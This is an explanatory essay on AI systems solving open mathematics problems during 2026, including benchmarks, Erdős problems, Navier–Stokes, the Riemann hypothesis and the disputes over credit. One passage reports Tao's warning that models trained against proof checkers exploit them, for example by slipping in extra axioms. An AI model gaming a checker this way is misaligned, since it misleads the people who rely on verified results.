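The last two scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which also reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3.

The table exaggerates the progress, because the test changed in between. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. A model that solved all of the other 31 might therefore have scored only about 62% on the original version. But faulty problems can't account for the whole rise to 88%, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. OpenAI's access to part of the test, which it paid for, can't account for it either, because Anthropic's model has the top score.

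Long solutions and specialist techniques evidently did not stop models when the problem had a definite answer. But the setter had still guaranteed that an answer existed, and models had already reached right answers on the USAMO that they could not prove.

### The Erdős problems

Open problems come with no such guarantee. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, some with cash prizes. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. Some of the problems were famous conjectures, and others had attracted almost no attention since Erdős wrote them down. Bloom listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution.

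That definition led to an embarrassment in October 2025, when Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he hadn't known about, and Demis Hassabis also criticized the announcement. Proofs found in existing papers don't count towards the prediction about discovery. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) revisits the episode.

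The first new proofs came from hobbyists. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college early after studying some mathematics, fed batches of problems to OpenAI's public models. On Christmas morning they posted a proof for Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about divisibility, and nobody found an earlier proof. Barreto checked the logic with Harmonic's Aristotle, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

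Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told that a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. This is good evidence for the sceptics' first premise, since the model's progress did depend on the assumption that a solution existed. But the premise does little to support the sceptics' case, because a user can supply that assumption by putting a false statement in the prompt.

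Only 1–2% of attempts on Erdős problems succeeded, according to a database cited in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Even at that rate, one pass through 650 open problems would solve seven to 13, enough for a steady supply of announcements. Google DeepMind's searches had similarly low success rates. In January it examined about 700 problems, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine. In May another of its teams announced that an agent had settled nine of 353 problems, at a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom count more strictly in *FrontierMath Erdős*. By their count, the nine formal statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously settled four.

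Most of the early solutions were to obscure problems, and many were simple modifications of well-known techniques. The hobbyists' best result, on Problem 1196, went further. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Price and Barreto published the result in May with Terence Tao and other established mathematicians.

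### First Proof

A model that solves an obscure problem may have been trained on something close to the solution. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof to reduce that risk. They published ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never posted online, encrypted their solutions, and gave everyone a week to try the problems. Experts had to judge the answers because most were proofs in prose.

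In the organisers' own trials, public models had solved two of the ten. Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, did best during the week itself. Most of the experts Google DeepMind consulted accepted six of its solutions, though they disagreed about one. OpenAI first thought an internal model had probably solved six, then conceded that one of those proofs was likely wrong. Its staff had suggested strategies for some problems and picked the best of several attempts. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had expected two or three correct solutions from public models and said ten would have been very surprising.

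Judging the proofs took much longer than producing them. Some that looked credible at first had gaps, and it was even harder to decide whether a correct proof was original. Tao found that a couple of the proofs differed from the organisers' own, while others resembled published arguments.

The organisers ran four AI systems themselves for a second round. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions as a journal would, without knowing who had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. First Proof avoided problems with familiar techniques or published solutions, but its problems all had short proofs, and the organisers knew they could be solved.

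### Tao and Chen in March 2026

On 4 March Tao discussed these results in Los Angeles with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. In the transcript, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he estimates that AI had solved 20 or 30 Erdős problems with fairly little human supervision. Nearly all came from what he called the long tail, questions that almost nobody had followed up. By his account, AI was making up for a lack of attention to these questions, and had "not really helped" with the ones that mathematicians had already worked hard on.

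Tao used AI to search the literature, write code and prove small lemmas he didn't want to work out himself, but he hadn't found it useful for thinking about a problem at the deepest level. He expected AI to do best where checking is strict. If a machine produces hundreds of strategies and only a person can judge them, the person becomes the bottleneck. He also warned that a model trained against a checker will exploit its weaknesses, for example by adding an extra axiom to a formal proof.

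He thought people would have to choose goals more carefully. Someone who hikes to a waterfall also sees wildlife, meets other hikers and notices better places to visit, while someone who goes by helicopter sees only the waterfall. Mathematicians used to set each other problems without saying that they also wanted the failed attempts and side discoveries, which are missing when an AI delivers only the proof.

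Chen agreed that experts had to say which problems mattered, and said he had asked a physicist to draw up such a list for OpenAI. He measured progress by how long a model could work unaided. A year earlier, models could work for minutes, and he expected them to work for several days within another year. He said that what OpenAI's models had proved so far was "good and all", but he hoped for a really big breakthrough.

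### The unit distance problem

The limit that Tao had put on AI's successes held for eleven weeks, until OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A 10 by 10 square grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and choosing the spacing more carefully gives slightly more for large n. Erdős predicted that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains.

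Most mathematicians believed him. The model, which OpenAI described as a general-purpose reasoning model, found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grids by a factor that grows like a fixed power of n. The construction used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem before. Timothy Gowers, who had judged AlphaProof's olympiad solutions two years earlier, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

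The result is strong evidence against the idea that AI needs to know in advance which statement is true, since expert opinion had favored the wrong answer for eighty years. Within weeks, people had improved its bound, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove another conjecture of Erdős for real numbers.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, all from an early version of its next model, Astra. The descriptions below come from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

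| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill space in many dimensions |
| Codes | Exponentially better bounds on the size of binary codes, used in error correction |
| Non-sofic groups | Proof that some groups cannot be approximated by finite ones in a standard sense |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Disproof: the algebras built from certain groups don't always identify the group |
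| Arithmetic circuits | New lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent, a function of a matrix |
| Quantum games | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player game at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Finding even a roughly closest lattice point is hard, a question related to cryptography |
| Ehrhart's conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior lattice point |
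| Triangle Ramsey numbers | Growth faster than any exponential |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to two Erdős problems, 146 and 180 |

Humans prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, a figure that excludes failed attempts on other problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems, though it had not spent much on each.

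The advances vary in size. In sphere packing, the upper bound on density in d dimensions fell from about 2^(−0.5991d) to 2^(−0.6044d), according to Sina's *2000 美元！AI 攻克 10 大菲尔兹奖级难题，62 页手稿公开* (2026). The earlier exponent had not been improved since 1978. In 1,000 dimensions, the change lowers the bound by a factor of roughly 40, but it doesn't determine the maximum density.

### Triangles in many colours

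The Ramsey result is the easiest of the ten to explain. It concerns N points, with every pair joined by a line in one of k colours. The Ramsey number for triangles is the smallest N for which some three points must form a triangle in a single colour. With two colours it is 6. Five points can avoid such a triangle if they form a pentagon with red sides and blue diagonals.

Each extra colour at least doubles the number of points that can be joined without creating a single-colour triangle. Two copies of a colouring that has no such triangle can be combined by drawing every line between them in a new colour. Any three points include two from the same copy, and the line between those two isn't in the new colour, so no single-colour triangle appears. Better constructions had raised this multiplier from 2 to about 3.28. An upper bound from 1955, however, grows like the factorial of the number of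 colours, so its multiplier keeps rising. *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles* lists a $100 prize for deciding whether the true multiplier levels off.

OpenAI proved that it doesn't. For some constant c, the Ramsey number with k colours is at least

(c × k^(1/3) / log k)^k.

*Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential* (Steiner, 2026) outlines the construction, which proceeds in stages. Each stage makes many copies, or blocks, of the colouring from the stage before. Every block has its own palette, a set of colours not used for the lines inside it. A line between two blocks must have a colour that is in exactly one of their palettes.

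Three points in three different blocks can't form a red triangle. At least two of the three blocks must either both have red in their palettes or both lack it, and the line between the points in those two blocks can't be red. Triangles inside one block are impossible because the previous stage had none.

In the remaining case, two points, u and w, are in one block and a third, v, is in another. The construction handles this by also giving every point a label for each colour, with two points joined by a red line always having different red labels. If red is used inside the first block, the construction makes all the points there with red lines to v have the same red label. So if u and w both have red lines to v, their red labels match, and the line between them isn't red.

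The arrangement rests on an idea from hat puzzles. Two people each wear a red or blue hat and see only the other's. If one guesses that the hats match and the other guesses that they differ, one of them is always right. In the construction, one fixed rule gives guesses for u's labels for certain colours based on v's labels, and a second gives guesses for v's labels based on u's. At least one guess is always correct, and the line between u and v takes the colour of that guess. If the guess is about u's red label, it depends only on v, so every other point in u's block that has a red line to v must have the same red label.

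Stage j adds t colours and multiplies the number of points by roughly j to the power t, so each new colour multiplies it by about j, compared with 2 in simple doubling. For the guessing rules to work, t has to be roughly the square of the number of stages. Ignoring logarithms, H stages therefore use about H³ colours, which is why the formula contains a cube root.

### How new the ideas were

The hat-guessing lemma came from earlier work, and the most serious objections to the August results were about this kind of borrowing. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He called this research misconduct in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The key step in the proof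 about non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, said these papers contradicted OpenAI's statement that there had been no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI changed the wording and promised small updates to the paper.

The proofs show why the sceptics' premise about techniques is wrong, whoever deserves the credit for them. A contestant has to know a few dozen methods well, while a researcher can draw on the whole literature, which is far more than one person can read. A model trained on most of it can try combinations that no specialist would think of. Fournier-Facio regarded the non-sofic proof as a combination of existing ideas, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Many good mathematics papers combine existing ideas in this way.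 None of the ten results shows that AI can invent a new theory, which Tao thought was the hardest kind of work to verify.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao raised much the same objections to AI's research results as he had to its olympiad scores, chiefly that failures went unreported and that attempts, costs and human help went undisclosed. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to meet most of these objections. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The checker rejected any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, which rules out the trick Tao had described in March.

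Four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none of the 68, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, in 15 and 16 hours. Including failed attempts, each solution cost about $10,000, fifty times the $200 average implied by OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Bloom had chosen harder problems and Astra had to write every proof in Lean within the budget, but the gap gives some idea of how much is left out when only successes are listed.

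With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. One was Problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for a set of four, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power n, and Astra disproved this.

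These results also bear on the premise about length. Christiano had guessed that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as an olympiad problem, and a model that works unaided for 15 hours or more is part of the way there. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month.

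### Who chose the problems

A person posed the question in each of these cases. Erdős wrote the conjectures, Bloom collected them and settled what the ambiguous ones meant, and OpenAI's staff decided which problems Astra should try. Of the sceptics' four premises, only the one about posing questions is still consistent with the evidence up to August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures only problem solving. They quote Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

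The later history of the Ramsey result is a good example of the division of labour. Raphael Steiner, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, was interested in a question about colouring the points of a network so that joined points have different colours. If a network needs very many colours, must it contain a part that has no triangles and still needs at least k colours? Vojtěch Rödl proved in 1977 that it must, but his proof required the whole network to need an enormous number of colours, a tower of powers whose height grows faster than k².

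Steiner (2026), in *Locally bipartite subgraphs via multicolor Ramsey numbers*, noticed that a colouring without single-colour triangles can be used to split any network into triangle-free pieces. If the multiplier in the Ramsey problem had stayed at 3.28, the most his argument could have guaranteed is a piece that needs four colours. Because OpenAI had shown that the multiplier grows without limit, he could guarantee a piece that needs any given number of colours, and he replaced Rödl's tower bound with a single exponential. To exclude longer odd cycles too, he needed a stronger Ramsey bound, and ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found the idea for its proof. In his disclosure, Steiner credits the model with that idea and himself with seeing that the two problems were connected.

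## Famous open problems proved, September to November 2026

Until September 2026, most of the open problems that AI had solved were known only to mathematicians. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, and settled long-standing questions in optimisation and quantum computing.

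### Can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to moving fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The term (u · ∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The viscous term νΔu spreads it out again.

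A much simpler equation shows how these two effects compete. Suppose a speed v changes at the rate v² − 2v, where v² stands for the concentration and −2v for the friction. If v starts at 1, the rate is initially −1 and v decays towards zero. If it starts at 3, the rate is initially 3, and v grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite after about 0.55 units of time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blow-up. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the full equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could blow up.

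A blow-up doesn't need infinite energy. If the fast-moving region shrinks to half its width while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it halves.

The official problem has four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a box that repeats (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force sets a still fluid moving, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit. No real fluid can do this, so the theorem identifies a point at which the equations stop describing real fluids.

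Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa devised the strategy of using a force. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) explains it by writing the equation as N(u) = f. The construction starts with a flow u₁ and the force f₁ that drives it. It then adds a finer ripple u₂, chosen so that N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) is nearly zero, so the ripple needs hardly any extra force. It repeats this step with ever finer ripples, each starting closer to the moment of blow-up.

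The force can stay smooth even when the speed doesn't, as in this made-up example. Suppose ripple number n adds 1 to the top speed, has 2ⁿ waves per metre and needs an extra force of size 2^(−n²). The speeds then add up to infinity. For the total force to be smooth, its slope, the slope of its slope and so on must all be finite. Taking the slope k times multiplies the nth extra force by about 2^(kn), giving 2^(kn − n²). This shrinks so fast once n is larger than k that the sum over all the ripples is finite.

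### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set an internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. The model ran as many agents that could execute code, read a cached copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove statement A or B, and others tried to prove C or D.

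The researchers also gave the agents easier problems, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on these for about 50 hours and found a blow-up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and switched them to a newer version of the model. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

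A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. According to OpenAI, people chose the problems, decided where to concentrate the agents and passed ideas between groups, but the agents came up with the ideas.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Noam Brown, who had worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of those tokens, 56 times as many as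 NVIDIA's system used at the 2026 IMO. They would cost $6.5 million at the same prices.

OpenAI published the Lean proof together with an ordinary written one. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) says that producing such formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof an AI model had found.

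### The dispute over credit

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had been extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method for about a year in a private collaboration, with a lot of help from language models. On 15 August they proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, which Scientific American called both a monumental achievement and a key step towards Navier–Stokes.

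Buckmaster released a statement the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he alleged that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then used the same method to solve the full problem. Buckmaster argued that almost nobody else was working on smooth forces, and that a model given only the problem was unlikely to take that direction within days. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions, and that it hadn't answered when he asked. He also said that OpenAI proposed he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, and that he refused.

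OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before they published it. It said it had offered them a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, and it credited them with the forced Euler result. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." He pointed out that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. But according to Howlett, its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

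The similarity isn't enough to show copying. The official problem allows a force in statements C and D, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public, so agents with a copy of the internet could have found the strategy there. In that case, much of the credit for the strategy still belongs to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster had already given them much of the credit for his own results and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. OpenAI's manuscript lists "OPENAI" as its only author. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), someone signing as "a worried Belgian researcher" objects that this makes it impossible to tell what the company's staff, its agents and earlier mathematicians each contributed.

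Mathematicians had already tried in June to agree on rules for credit, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration reserves credit for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

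The rumour helped OpenAI even if the company saw none of the pair's mathematics. Contestants know that their problem has a solution, and sceptics had argued that AI depended on knowing this. OpenAI's researchers started their search because they believed somebody had just succeeded, but they were partly wrong, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved only the Euler version. Barreto and Price had used a similar false belief when they worded their prompts to make open Erdős problems look easier.

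Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard the unforced version as the real problem. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again relying heavily on AI, proved that a flow with no outside force can blow up too. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the expected routes. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it.

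Suppose each copy is half as wide and twice as fast as the one before. It then takes a quarter of the time to produce the next copy, so the infinite series takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 of the first period. Tao lists a Lean proof with the paper, but Faisal reported a day later that the pair had not yet released the numerical calculation behind it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number t, about one whole number in ln t is prime, so adding up 1/ln t from 2 to x should give roughly the number of primes up to x. When x is a million, the estimate is 78,627 and the actual count is 78,498, a difference of 129.

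Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

extended to complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, each zero of the function adds an error of size roughly x^σ, where σ is the real part of the zero. The hypothesis is that σ is always 1/2, so the error is never much larger than √x. For x = 10²⁰, √x is 10¹⁰, whereas a single zero with σ = 0.9 would allow errors of around 10¹⁸, a hundred million times as large. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over primes in regular sequences, such as those that end in 7.

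Claude had failed at the problem in August. According to Anthropic, it instead found a related new result, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined. Alpöge's timeline for the successful attempt covers 41 days. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the timeline begins on 6 October with a determinant (a number computed from a grid of numbers) that OpenAI published that day. OpenAI's AI had produced the determinant, which gave Claude a starting point.

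The proof derives from S. A. Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, which concerns curves over finite number systems. To count the points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at all of them, with each zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten points. This method is hard to apply to the ordinary primes because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

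Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided Claude to a similar situation for the primes. Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of primes up to X, it suggested a chain of √X links, or 1,000 links when X is one million. Alpöge found this suggestion astonishing and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He used his expertise to set the direction, and Claude supplied a decisive idea and most of the technical work.

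### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the argument. He released only a Lean proof instead of a huge, unreadable manuscript. At 17 million lines, the Lean proof was also too long for anyone to read through. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

They had confirmed four things. The statement was the right one, because it came from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where specialists had already vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had shown that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers had accepted an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, in case Lean's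 logic itself had a flaw.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted this version too, in a five-hour run.

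Understanding the proof is taking much longer. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the original hypothesis alone, which takes 13 intermediate statements from the Lean version without proving them. Tao called the proof the least "digested" of the three results released on 20 November. On a first look, it seemed to him to use the full power of modern number theory and geometry.

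### Linear programming and long paths

On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two open problems in linear programming, the task of finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation.

Suppose a baker earns 3 on each tray of bread and 2 on each tray of cake. The oven holds four trays, and there is enough flour for three trays of bread. On a graph of bread against cake, the possible plans form a shape with four corners: nothing, three trays of bread, three of bread and one of cake, and four of cake. These earn 0, 9, 11 and 8. The best plan always lies at a corner, so a program can start at one corner and move along the edges as long as the profit rises. Here the profit rises from 0 to 9 to 11, and the program stops.

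Real problems may have thousands of products and limits, so the shape has many dimensions and far too many corners to check. Older algorithms with a guaranteed speed take more steps when the numbers have more digits, such as when the profit on bread is 3.14159 instead of 3. OpenAI's new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", which means the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many products and limits there are, and grows no faster than a fixed power of their total number.

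The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that between any two corners there is a path whose number of edges is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. OpenAI disproved it, and Lean accepted the proof. Kalai (2026) also wrote about the result, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. The result means that a program that only walks along edges may need far too many steps, even if it always chooses the best edge, so a fast general algorithm has to use another method.

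### What a quantum computer can skip

Earlier in November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. For some problems, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. The inputs to these problems have a special structure, such as a repeating pattern, which random data almost never has. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that the exponential saving disappears without such structure.

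The theorem is about polynomials whose variables are bits (0 or 1) and whose value is always between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies noticeably from one input to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. The low-degree condition is necessary, as a majority vote among many bits shows. The result of the vote varies a lot although no single bit matters much, and the polynomial that describes it has a very high degree.

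If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary program can therefore estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit and substituting its value into the polynomial. After a moderate number of reads, the probability hardly varies for most inputs, so the program can output its average.

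Physical Superintelligence's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof checker Lean accepted it. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that experts have also read and understood the proof. Nobody can yet say the same of the Riemann proof.

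### 372 problems out of 4,000

OpenAI's release of 6 October gives some idea of how often these systems fail, which individual successes don't show. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Its success rate was therefore about 9%, and lower for complete solutions, because the 372 include partial progress.

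Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to read the other 400 or so to find any mistakes.

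Without knowing that the model tried 4,000 problems, nobody could tell whether it was good at mathematics or had tried an enormous number of problems. A model that succeeded 1% of the time could have produced a list of the same length from 37,200 problems. A mathematician with one problem of her own needs to know the success rate. If her problem resembled OpenAI's, she could expect a chance of about one in eleven that the model would make progress.

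The available rates have risen during 2026, although the problems in these trials differ too much in difficulty for an exact comparison.

| Trial | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | About 700 | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9, by the company's count | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra within budget | 68 | 2 | 3% |
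| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372, including partial progress | 9% |

A list of successes also leaves out the kinds of problems a system can't solve. In September OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one, though it reassigned the agents working on the others before they had finished.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, whereas previously they could wonder whether AI was solving only famous problems that happened to suit it. The proof also came much sooner than forecasters expected. Shortly before it, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, and in July it had still been in the 2040s. Some users don't update their answers often, so the real expectation was probably a little earlier,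 but nowhere near 2026.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists objected to the way AI companies were using mathematics. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that language models can solve major open problems, but says that companies harm mathematics and mathematicians by using such problems as a benchmark.

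In the past, nobody could solve a famous problem without a new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for this understanding, and that large numbers of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". They also complained that companies rushed to announce results without properly describing their methods or earlier work. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed.

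Alpöge and Buckmaster's forced Euler proof is an example of how rushing to publish can leave a proof hard to understand. Tao recounts that they had called the AI's first version the worst write-up in the history of mathematics and were spending weeks making it readable. They published before they had finished because of the rumours and OpenAI's plans. Tao needed a half-hour phone call with Buckmaster to understand the main ideas.

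Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among the second group and didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He accepted that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive cubes, which later helped him understand polynomials.

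The replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) were sharper. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expected the objections to become less convincing over time. He wrote that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, and that the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can completely absorb. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery too. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results. But he thought it naive to expect companies to share mathematicians' goals, and pointed out that universities had themselves spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they published.

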